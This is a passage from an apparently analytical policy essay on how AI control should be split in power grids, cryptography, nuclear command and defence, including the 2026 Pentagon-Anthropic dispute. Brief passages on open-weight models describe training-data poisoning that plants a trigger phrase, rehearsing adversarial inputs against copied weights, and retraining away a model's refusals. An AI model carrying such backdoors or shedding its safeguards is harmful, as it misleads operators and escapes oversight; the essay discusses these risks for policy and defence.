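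Control rooms had far less time to help during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report on it that October. A transformer connecting power plants near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz about 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces within the following two seconds. By 12:33:24, both countries' grids had collapsed. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about four the next morning.

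The main problem was excessive voltage rather than a shortage of power. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which sustains the electric and magnetic fields in the grid but does no useful work. As voltage rose, plants disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection tended to push the voltage higher. The grid's automatic defences then cut off customers because the frequency was falling, but cutting demand tends to raise voltage further.

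The Spanish government's inquiry found failures by both the central grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and local plants. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional power stations to help control voltage, but did not replace one that became unavailable the evening before. It disputed the criticism of its planning. Several of the other stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted limit. Spanish rules also required most wind and solar plants to keep a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so they did not respond to changes in local voltage.

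A central veto could not have saved the grid in those 27 seconds. Better planning the day before or better rules for local devices might have. The centre also lacked some information. ENTSO-E's panel could not tell whether a 317 MW rise in net demand just before the collapse came from customers using more power or from small generators, mostly rooftop solar panels, switching off. The two blackouts show both sides of Perrow's dilemma as it applies to the grid.

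Any AI that controls local equipment needs testing alongside thousands of other devices. A model that disconnects a solar farm at the first sign of high voltage may be protecting that farm correctly, but if every farm uses the same model, they may all disconnect at once and bring down the grid.

### One supplier or many

One supplier's mistake can spread quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The update called for 21 inputs where the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

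Those machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. Some customers ran older versions of CrowdStrike's software as a precaution, but this did not protect them because the faulty file was a type of update that went to all customers at once.

An AI supplier could fail in the same way if hundreds of utilities used its model and received each new version on the same day. The failure could also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a model that slightly misjudges demand or gives bad advice during a rare storm would appear to be working. An attacker who found one input that misled the model could reuse it against all of those utilities.

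However, separate systems are not necessarily safer, because many small operators can't defend themselves well. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September did not fully comply with security requirements. Some had never changed the default passwords on their equipment. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an August 2026 open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. A town with one part-time technician would probably be safer with a good shared service than with its own system.

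A shared supplier can make each operator safer but expose all of them to a single failure. Suppose 100 operators defend themselves, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. A shared supplier reduces that chance to 1%, but also has a 1% chance of failing and disabling all its customers.

| Arrangement | Average number of failures a year | Chance that at least 20 operators fail |
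|---|---|---|
| 100 separate defences | 5 | About 1 in 10 million |
| One shared supplier | 2 | 1% |
| Two suppliers with 50 customers each | 2 | 2% |

The shared supplier cuts the average number of failures by 60% but makes a mass failure about 100,000 times more likely. Splitting the customers between two independent suppliers doubles the chance that 50 operators fail together, but the chance that both suppliers fail is only 1 in 10,000. The split is worthwhile if the country can cope with losing half its operators, but not otherwise.

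Grid engineers already have a rough measure of how much power a system can lose at once. Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to survive a loss of 3,000 MW. If one company's AI managed 60,000 MW of batteries, solar farms and car chargers, an error that shifted 5% of that power would use up the whole reserve. A regulator could therefore limit how much power one supplier's software may control, or how quickly the software may change it. This limit alone would not be enough, because the early disconnections in Spain were smaller than 3,000 MW and the collapse began with a voltage problem.

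Staged updates would also help. If CrowdStrike's update had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, it would have disabled about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. But urgent security repairs would also reach everyone else later. Operators could delay routine changes longer than repairs to flaws that attackers are already using.

### Guidance and law

CISA and its partners leave most decisions about AI to the infrastructure operator. They recommend that operators know where a supplier hosts its models, ask whether the product can run on site without continuous internet access, and be able to turn off AI features. Where possible, equipment should send data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent route back in. If the AI performs badly, the operator should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff also need to keep practising the manual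 skills they would use in a failure.

CISA and the other agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. This is sensible for dispatch, but a relay acts too fast for a human to approve each action. For faster systems, the agencies recommend safety thresholds and independent sensors that trigger human intervention, and acknowledge that a problem can escalate before anyone notices. A reasonable reading is that humans should approve the limits of a fast system in advance and investigate when it reaches them.

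On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced further joint guidance, this time on AI agents, which warns that agents may gain more access than their operators intended, behave unexpectedly or leave it unclear who is responsible for their actions. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance calls for gradual deployment, rigorous monitoring and human oversight. Another joint publication, CI Fortify, urges operators to prepare to isolate vital systems during an attack, according to SecurityBrief UK. An operator that plans to disconnect from outside networks cannot depend on an AI model it can reach only through them. Open-weight models have an advantage here because a utility can run a copy on its own machines.

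CISA's December 2025 guidance is voluntary, which is a weakness where one careless operator can endanger its neighbours. The guidance notes that most international technical standards for AI suit office computers better than industrial equipment.

The European Union's AI Act is more binding. It classifies AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage the risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. It must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure within two days of learning of it. Suppliers in this category usually assess their own compliance, so the Act works as a common standard rather than a licensing system.

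The Act's category of safety components is narrower than it sounds. Its introductory text describes them as components that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the system to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An AI that ran electricity dispatch might therefore fall outside the category, even though its failure could cause a blackout. The text also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so an AI version of CrowdStrike's product would not be covered. Other EU laws cover cybersecurity, but the AI Act's rules for safety components would not prevent a mass failure like CrowdStrike's.

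The EU has postponed the start of these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 through amendments known as the digital omnibus. Systems on the market by the starting date are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Since grid equipment often stays in service for decades, a model that a utility installs in 2027 could remain outside the rules for a long time.

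### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

At the end of 2026, AI companies found a weakness that many kinds of infrastructure may share. Cryptography keeps messages secret, and digital signatures let a machine check that a command or software update is genuine. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography helps protect electricity grids as well as bank logins. An attacker who could forge signatures might send a power station a malicious update that appeared to come from the manufacturer.

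Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so users have to replace the affected cryptography rather than fix one faulty program. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

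Three days earlier, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA had made the news public in a joint statement. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive US networks, told the operators of those networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

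Discovery and disclosure were therefore highly centralized. Two companies made the discoveries, and the US government helped decide who was told. This gave defenders some time before attackers knew what to look for. The British agency did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the flaw. But two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third laboratory or a hostile state might do the same.

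The repair can't be central in the same way. Each operator has to find where it uses the old methods, install and test new software, and replace equipment that can't be updated. It also has to coordinate with everyone whose machines exchange messages with its own. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. US government deadlines are later. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to use new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

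Central suppliers can make parts of the repair much faster. Martin reports that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get this protection without doing anything. Automatic updates made the CrowdStrike failure so large, but they are an advantage in this case. Industrial controllers are harder to update, and the NSA warned that buying equipment without the new protection now could require costly replacements later.

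A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why some operators must start replacing their cryptography before an attack is possible. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old cryptography, and z the years until an attacker can break it. The information is at risk if x + y > z. Suppose a utility's network plans must stay secret for ten years, the replacement takes four, and a practical attack is eight years away. An attacker who records the plans just before the replacement is complete can read them for the last six years of the secrecy period. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. For signatures on commands, x is close to zero, so the main danger is equipment that still accepts the old signatures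 when an attack becomes possible.

Secrecy makes these decisions harder. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, told organisations to prioritise high-risk and critical systems but did not name the affected methods. Operators can therefore judge how important each system is, but not how exposed it is. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed replacement could itself take important systems down. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

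The secrecy has also been incomplete. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for keys and signatures. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken, in cryptographers' technical sense of the word. Skilled attackers can read the same clues, while a small water company may not understand them. Telling all operators which methods are affected, without publishing the attacks, would probably now help defenders more than attackers.

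The NSA may take more control of future discoveries in cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive research and a right to see significant findings first. They also say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the agency's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees the results. Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

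Giving the NSA this role also creates a conflict of interest. The agency spies on foreign communications, so it may benefit from a flaw for as long as infrastructure operators leave it unrepaired. An independent body required to warn operators by a fixed date would reduce that danger, but it would be one more place the secret could leak from.

A long pause would also slow the testing of the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin, the company said the result had no practical consequences for current systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some of these methods. NIST remains confident in its standards. If thousands of operators adopt them and someone later finds a serious flaw, they will all have to switch again. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster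 move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore measures an organisation's readiness by how easily it can change its cryptography rather than by its confidence in any one method.

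## Who should control AI used in defence?

Fewer people oppose central control of AI in defence than in most other fields. States claim a monopoly on organised force, and few of the people who want AI to be widely available also want private groups to run armed drones. Nobody can undo a strike, and one unit that attacks without orders could draw its country into a war. An armed force therefore needs someone with the authority to approve attacks beforehand.

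A government can hold that authority without directing every shot. Many armies practise "mission command", in which a commander sets the goal and leaves the method to subordinates. Under rules of engagement, units know in advance when they may fire.

### Jamming and speed

Jamming pushes decisions away from central control. In Ukraine, a drone pilot can lose the radio link in the last seconds before impact. Some drones avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable. Others carry software that keeps following a target after the pilot has picked it, so a human still chooses the target. If jamming cuts the link before the pilot has picked one, someone must have decided beforehand whether the drone may choose a target itself or must fly home or crash.

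Speed has a similar effect. A ship's radar may not detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon, about 30 km away. The crew then has about 100 seconds to respond if the missile travels at 300 metres per second, and about 30 seconds if it travels at 1,000. Many warships therefore carry guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles without further orders once an officer has switched them to automatic.

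Local control can also go badly wrong, because a unit with the authority to fire still depends on others for information. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both of its crew, after the battery's software mistook the aircraft for a missile. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and no link to their headquarters, because their communications equipment was still in transit. Headquarters would have had little more time to decide than the crew did, but it might have known whose aircraft it was.

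### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have the strictest central control of any weapons. The political scientist Peter Feaver called their basic problem the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Most measures that help meet one of these requirements make the other harder to meet.

Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft with only a few American guards. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in 1962. The locks, called permissive action links, are coded switches inside the weapon that block arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. A thief or rebellious officer who has the bomb therefore can't use it without the code.

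The two-person rule guards against insiders. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To launch American land-based missiles, two officers in an underground centre must turn switches too far apart for one person to reach. Normally a second centre must also act, so the launch needs four people.

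Requiring several officers to consent affects both the risk of an unauthorised launch and the risk that a valid order is not carried out. Suppose each officer would go along with an unauthorised launch 1% of the time and fail to carry out a valid order 5% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Consents needed | Unauthorised launch succeeds | Valid order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 1% | 5% |
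| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Requiring any two of three officers to agree is both safer and more reliable than relying on one officer. The advantage shrinks if all three trust the same false message, and it would be small if the officers were replaced by three copies of one AI model.

It also matters at what level of the chain of command consent is required. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and no other official has a formal veto. The locks and the two-person rule stop subordinates from acting without the president but do little to stop a president from acting rashly. Bills in Congress would have required a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but none has passed.

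Britain gives more weight to always being able to launch its nuclear missiles. Its submarines can fire without a code from outside, because a surprise attack might destroy the government that would send it. The prime minister leaves sealed instructions on board, and the main safeguard is that several crew members must cooperate to launch. Even a central lock depends on the people who operate it. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that the codes could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

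In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political statement with no inspections, and it does not keep AI out of the systems that warn of an attack, which can matter as much as the final decision. In 1983 Soviet satellites wrongly reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A leader with ten minutes to decide and a high-confidence AI warning might have only formal control of the decision. The incident channel the two countries agreed to in 2026 could help them check such a warning if officials answered in time.

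### The dispute over Claude

Everyone whose consent is needed in the nuclear chain of command acts for the state. The strongest AI models, however, are made by private companies, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may restrict how the armed forces use its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the department now also uses the name Department of War.

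According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked for a new contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

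Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives the example of using Claude to analyse Americans' location records. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

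The department argued mainly that no supplier should be able to veto a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time when they needed an exception to its limits. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, Michael took it as a sign that the company might interfere. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the department, arguing that commanders face uncertainty in planning if the supplier of an essential system reserves control over its lawful uses.

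On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

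Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
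| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but she found that its behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. It had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. By the time she ruled, the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

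The Washington majority thought good intentions did not matter under the broader law. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and the armed forces could not keep using an old one forever. In May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability helped to justify the designation. That reasoning would apply to every supplier of large models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the law as covering deception and subversion, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

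The designation under the broader law therefore remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

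### Whether a supplier may limit a state

The answer depends partly on how a supplier's limits work. If a contract rules out a use from the start, the buyer can plan around it or go elsewhere. A supplier that has to approve individual operations becomes part of the chain of command, and one that can switch off a service during a battle has the power to halt the army's operations. Some technologies do carry this last danger. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Anthropic had much less power over Claude. The district court found that the company could not see the department's prompts or change or shut down a deployed model, so its limits were promises in a contract. The call for an exception that Michael described would have come closer to a veto, although without any exception the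 use would have been forbidden altogether.

Anthropic's two limits also need different answers. Whether Claude can reliably run a weapon is a technical question. A manufacturer may know best how its product fails, but the department can test the model and might prove the manufacturer wrong. How far the state may watch its own citizens is a political question, and a company has no special authority to decide it. A group of organisations quoted in Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) argued that Americans should not have to rely on a company to defend their constitutional rights, because that is Congress's job. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) also treats Congress as a possible source of the limits.

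A law would bind both the department and every supplier, and voters could remove the people who wrote it. Until Congress passes one, permitting "all lawful uses" leaves much to the judgement of the executive, which interprets the law in secret operations that courts rarely see. A supplier's refusal is then one of the few outside checks, but a weak one, because the department can buy from a competitor that sets fewer restrictions.

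The department has a strong claim to choose its suppliers and to keep a product it distrusts out of its weapons, including those that contractors build. Its claim to stop those contractors from using the product in unrelated work is much weaker. Such a ban does little to protect military systems, and it makes other suppliers afraid to say what their models can't safely do.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

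The department's own main rule is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

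Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions, and if jamming prevents it from asking, it must stop. Senior officials therefore approve the type of weapon, and a commander sets the limits within which it can act quickly on each mission.

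The directive's main weakness is that the department can rewrite it without Congress. Anthropic's contract would have kept Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare even if the department had loosened its own rules, whereas a contract for "all lawful uses" would not have.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to hold further talks to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says the result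 was not a firm commitment.

The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Requiring everyone's consent is useful when the danger is a hasty launch, but in treaty talks it protects the status quo, which here is an absence of rules. Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 treaty against landmines did, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

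Inspection would be difficult even if states agreed. An inspector can count missile silos, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, which the owner could change the day after the inspection. Rules about conduct may be easier to apply. States could agree to keep records of who authorised each mission and within what limits, which would at least help investigators after an unlawful attack.

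### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It is meant to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo of 30 November set near-term deadlines for the preparations and a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must approve the plan (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

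The plan also leaves a role for the individual services. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each will set up its own component command. This arrangement could suit the technology. A central body can make sure that navy and army drones can exchange data, and can spread lessons from one service to the others. *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* (Tucker, 2026) points out that the command will have earlier experience to draw on. The Patriot accidents are an obvious source of lessons, because they involved an automated weapon, a crew in a hurry and poor information about friendly aircraft.

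The planned Autonomous Warfare Command will have its own budget and the power to buy equipment. Similar powers have let US Special Operations Command buy unusual equipment since the 1980s without waiting for the larger services. But Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept, relays warnings from former defence officials about waste and fraud, and describes purchasing powers that would weaken oversight. Hegseth also appointed Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, as one of three leaders of a study of future warfare. A body that buys quickly from a few favoured firms might also put the same software in thousands of weapons, creating a single point of failure. Congress could reduce both dangers by making approval conditional on independent testing and at least two suppliers for essential software.

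### Open-weight models in the armed forces

Open-weight models give militaries a way to avoid disputes like the one over Claude. A military with its own copy can run it on a ship or in a bunker with no outside connection, adapt it with secret data and keep using it even if its developer objects to the war. The department allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests how long it can take to replace a model that many systems use. An open model that is already tested and installed could serve as a backup.

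Openly released models are available to every army. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. Days later Meta said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

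An enemy that holds the same weights can also study them for as long as it likes. It might look for a camouflage pattern that makes the model overlook a tank, or text that misleads the model when it summarises captured documents. Further training on secret data changes the model, but tricks that work on the original often work on the adapted version too. Keeping the weights secret makes such attacks harder to prepare but does not prevent them.

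Someone may also have tampered with the model before its release. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. Closed models carry this risk too, but a military that downloads a foreign model may have no way to question the people who trained it. This is awkward for the United States because Chinese models dominate American firms' spending on open ones.

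Open weights would also have added less to the department's independence than it might seem. Its deployed copies of Claude were already beyond Anthropic's technical control. An open model would have removed the contractual limits, but the department would still have depended on someone else for the next version, unless it could train one itself. The department would also have lost a supplier with a duty to fix faults. A military that can retrain a model to accept any order can remove the refusals that might obstruct an illegal one, including an order to help with a coup.

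The military would avoid some of these problems by using closed models from several suppliers, each of which provides a copy that the military can keep running after a dispute. The contracts could specify which uses they exclude and how long support lasts after either side ends the agreement. Open models would then be most useful where a unit has to work without a connection and the task is modest, such as translating or planning repairs. The case for using open models to choose targets is much weaker, because an enemy gains most there from rehearsing against an exact copy.

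## Where could the line between restricted and open AI be drawn?

Any mixture of central and distributed control needs a rule for deciding which AI is restricted. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear energy in 1946, and the best-known American answer divided nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how to control nuclear energy internationally. A board of consultants wrote most of the committee's report. David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity agency, led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. The board first considered letting each country run its own nuclear plants under international inspection. It rejected the idea because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also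 make the explosive material for bombs. Inspectors would therefore have to guess at a government's intentions and detect small diversions of material in plants that the owners knew better than the inspectors did.

The board therefore proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines, run the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries, universities and companies could do the "safe" work, such as making medical isotopes and running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained other isotopes meant to make it useless for bombs unless it went through difficult further processing.

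This line was attractive mainly because a violation would be easy to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine breaks the rules, whatever its owner intends to do with the ore. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm the others without gaining a decisive lead.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when a UN commission approved the plan in December, and the plan went no further. Many historians doubt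 that Stalin, whose scientists were already working on a bomb, would have accepted even the original version. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

An AI agreement could fail for the same reason. If the line is drawn while one country leads, the others would have to accept being behind, and the leader will not want to give up its advantage before it trusts the inspectors.

The line also had a technical flaw. Within weeks of the report's publication, a group of scientists from the wartime bomb project warned that denaturing could not remove the danger by itself, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium of the kind that power reactors produce. The nearest AI equivalent of denaturing is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing its weights. That training is much easier to undo. Making denatured uranium usable in a bomb takes an industrial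 plant, but people can retrain an open-weight model to drop its safeguards with little money or effort, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident.

The analogy is strongest for the choice of where to put the line. The board looked for a scarce early step that nobody could skip or easily hide, and a very large training run is a reasonable candidate for such a step in AI. The analogy is weaker after that step, because anyone with a model's weights can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. The compute needed for a given AI ability also falls every year, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not changed much since 1946.

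### Six possible criteria

A line can depend on a model's training, its abilities, its uses or the people who have access to it.

| Criterion | How to measure it | Caught wrongly | Missed | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations used in training | Large, harmless models | Small models distilled from large ones | Old abilities slip below the line |
| Tested capability | Test what the model can do | Models that know a lot but give attackers little practical help | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out | New tools add abilities after the test |
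| Field of use | Look at the product's purpose | Minor tools in sensitive fields | General models that someone puts to a new use | Products spread across fields |
| Identity of the user | Check nationality, employer or credentials | Honest outsiders | Insiders and people with false accounts | Useless once the capability is public |
| Stage of production | See which step a company performs | Harmless work at the restricted stage | Dangerous abilities added later | Important work moves between stages |
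| Rank | Compare the model with the best in the world | Leading models that are harmless | Dangerous models lower in the ranking | Each model becomes free as others overtake it |

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to measure. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that process each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer can calculate this before training, so a compute line can apply to a model that doesn't exist yet.

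The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

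California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report about each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The EU and Californian thresholds determine who must meet a common standard, and neither forbids releasing weights.

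Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, an ability that once needed T operations needs only T/g^t, and a threshold of T covers only models that would originally have needed at least T·g^t. If T is 10^26 and g is 3, then after two years the old ability needs about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold covers only models that would originally have needed at least 9 × 10^26.

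Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute that language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8. In 2025, Ho and others used scores on many different tests and found a faster fall. The data for both estimates end before 2026, and g may have risen since, so the table also shows results for a g of 10.

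| Yearly factor g | Compute needed after two years for what once took 10^26 | Original requirement of the weakest model that a 10^26 line still catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2.8 (every 8 months) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |
| 5.3 (every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^27 |
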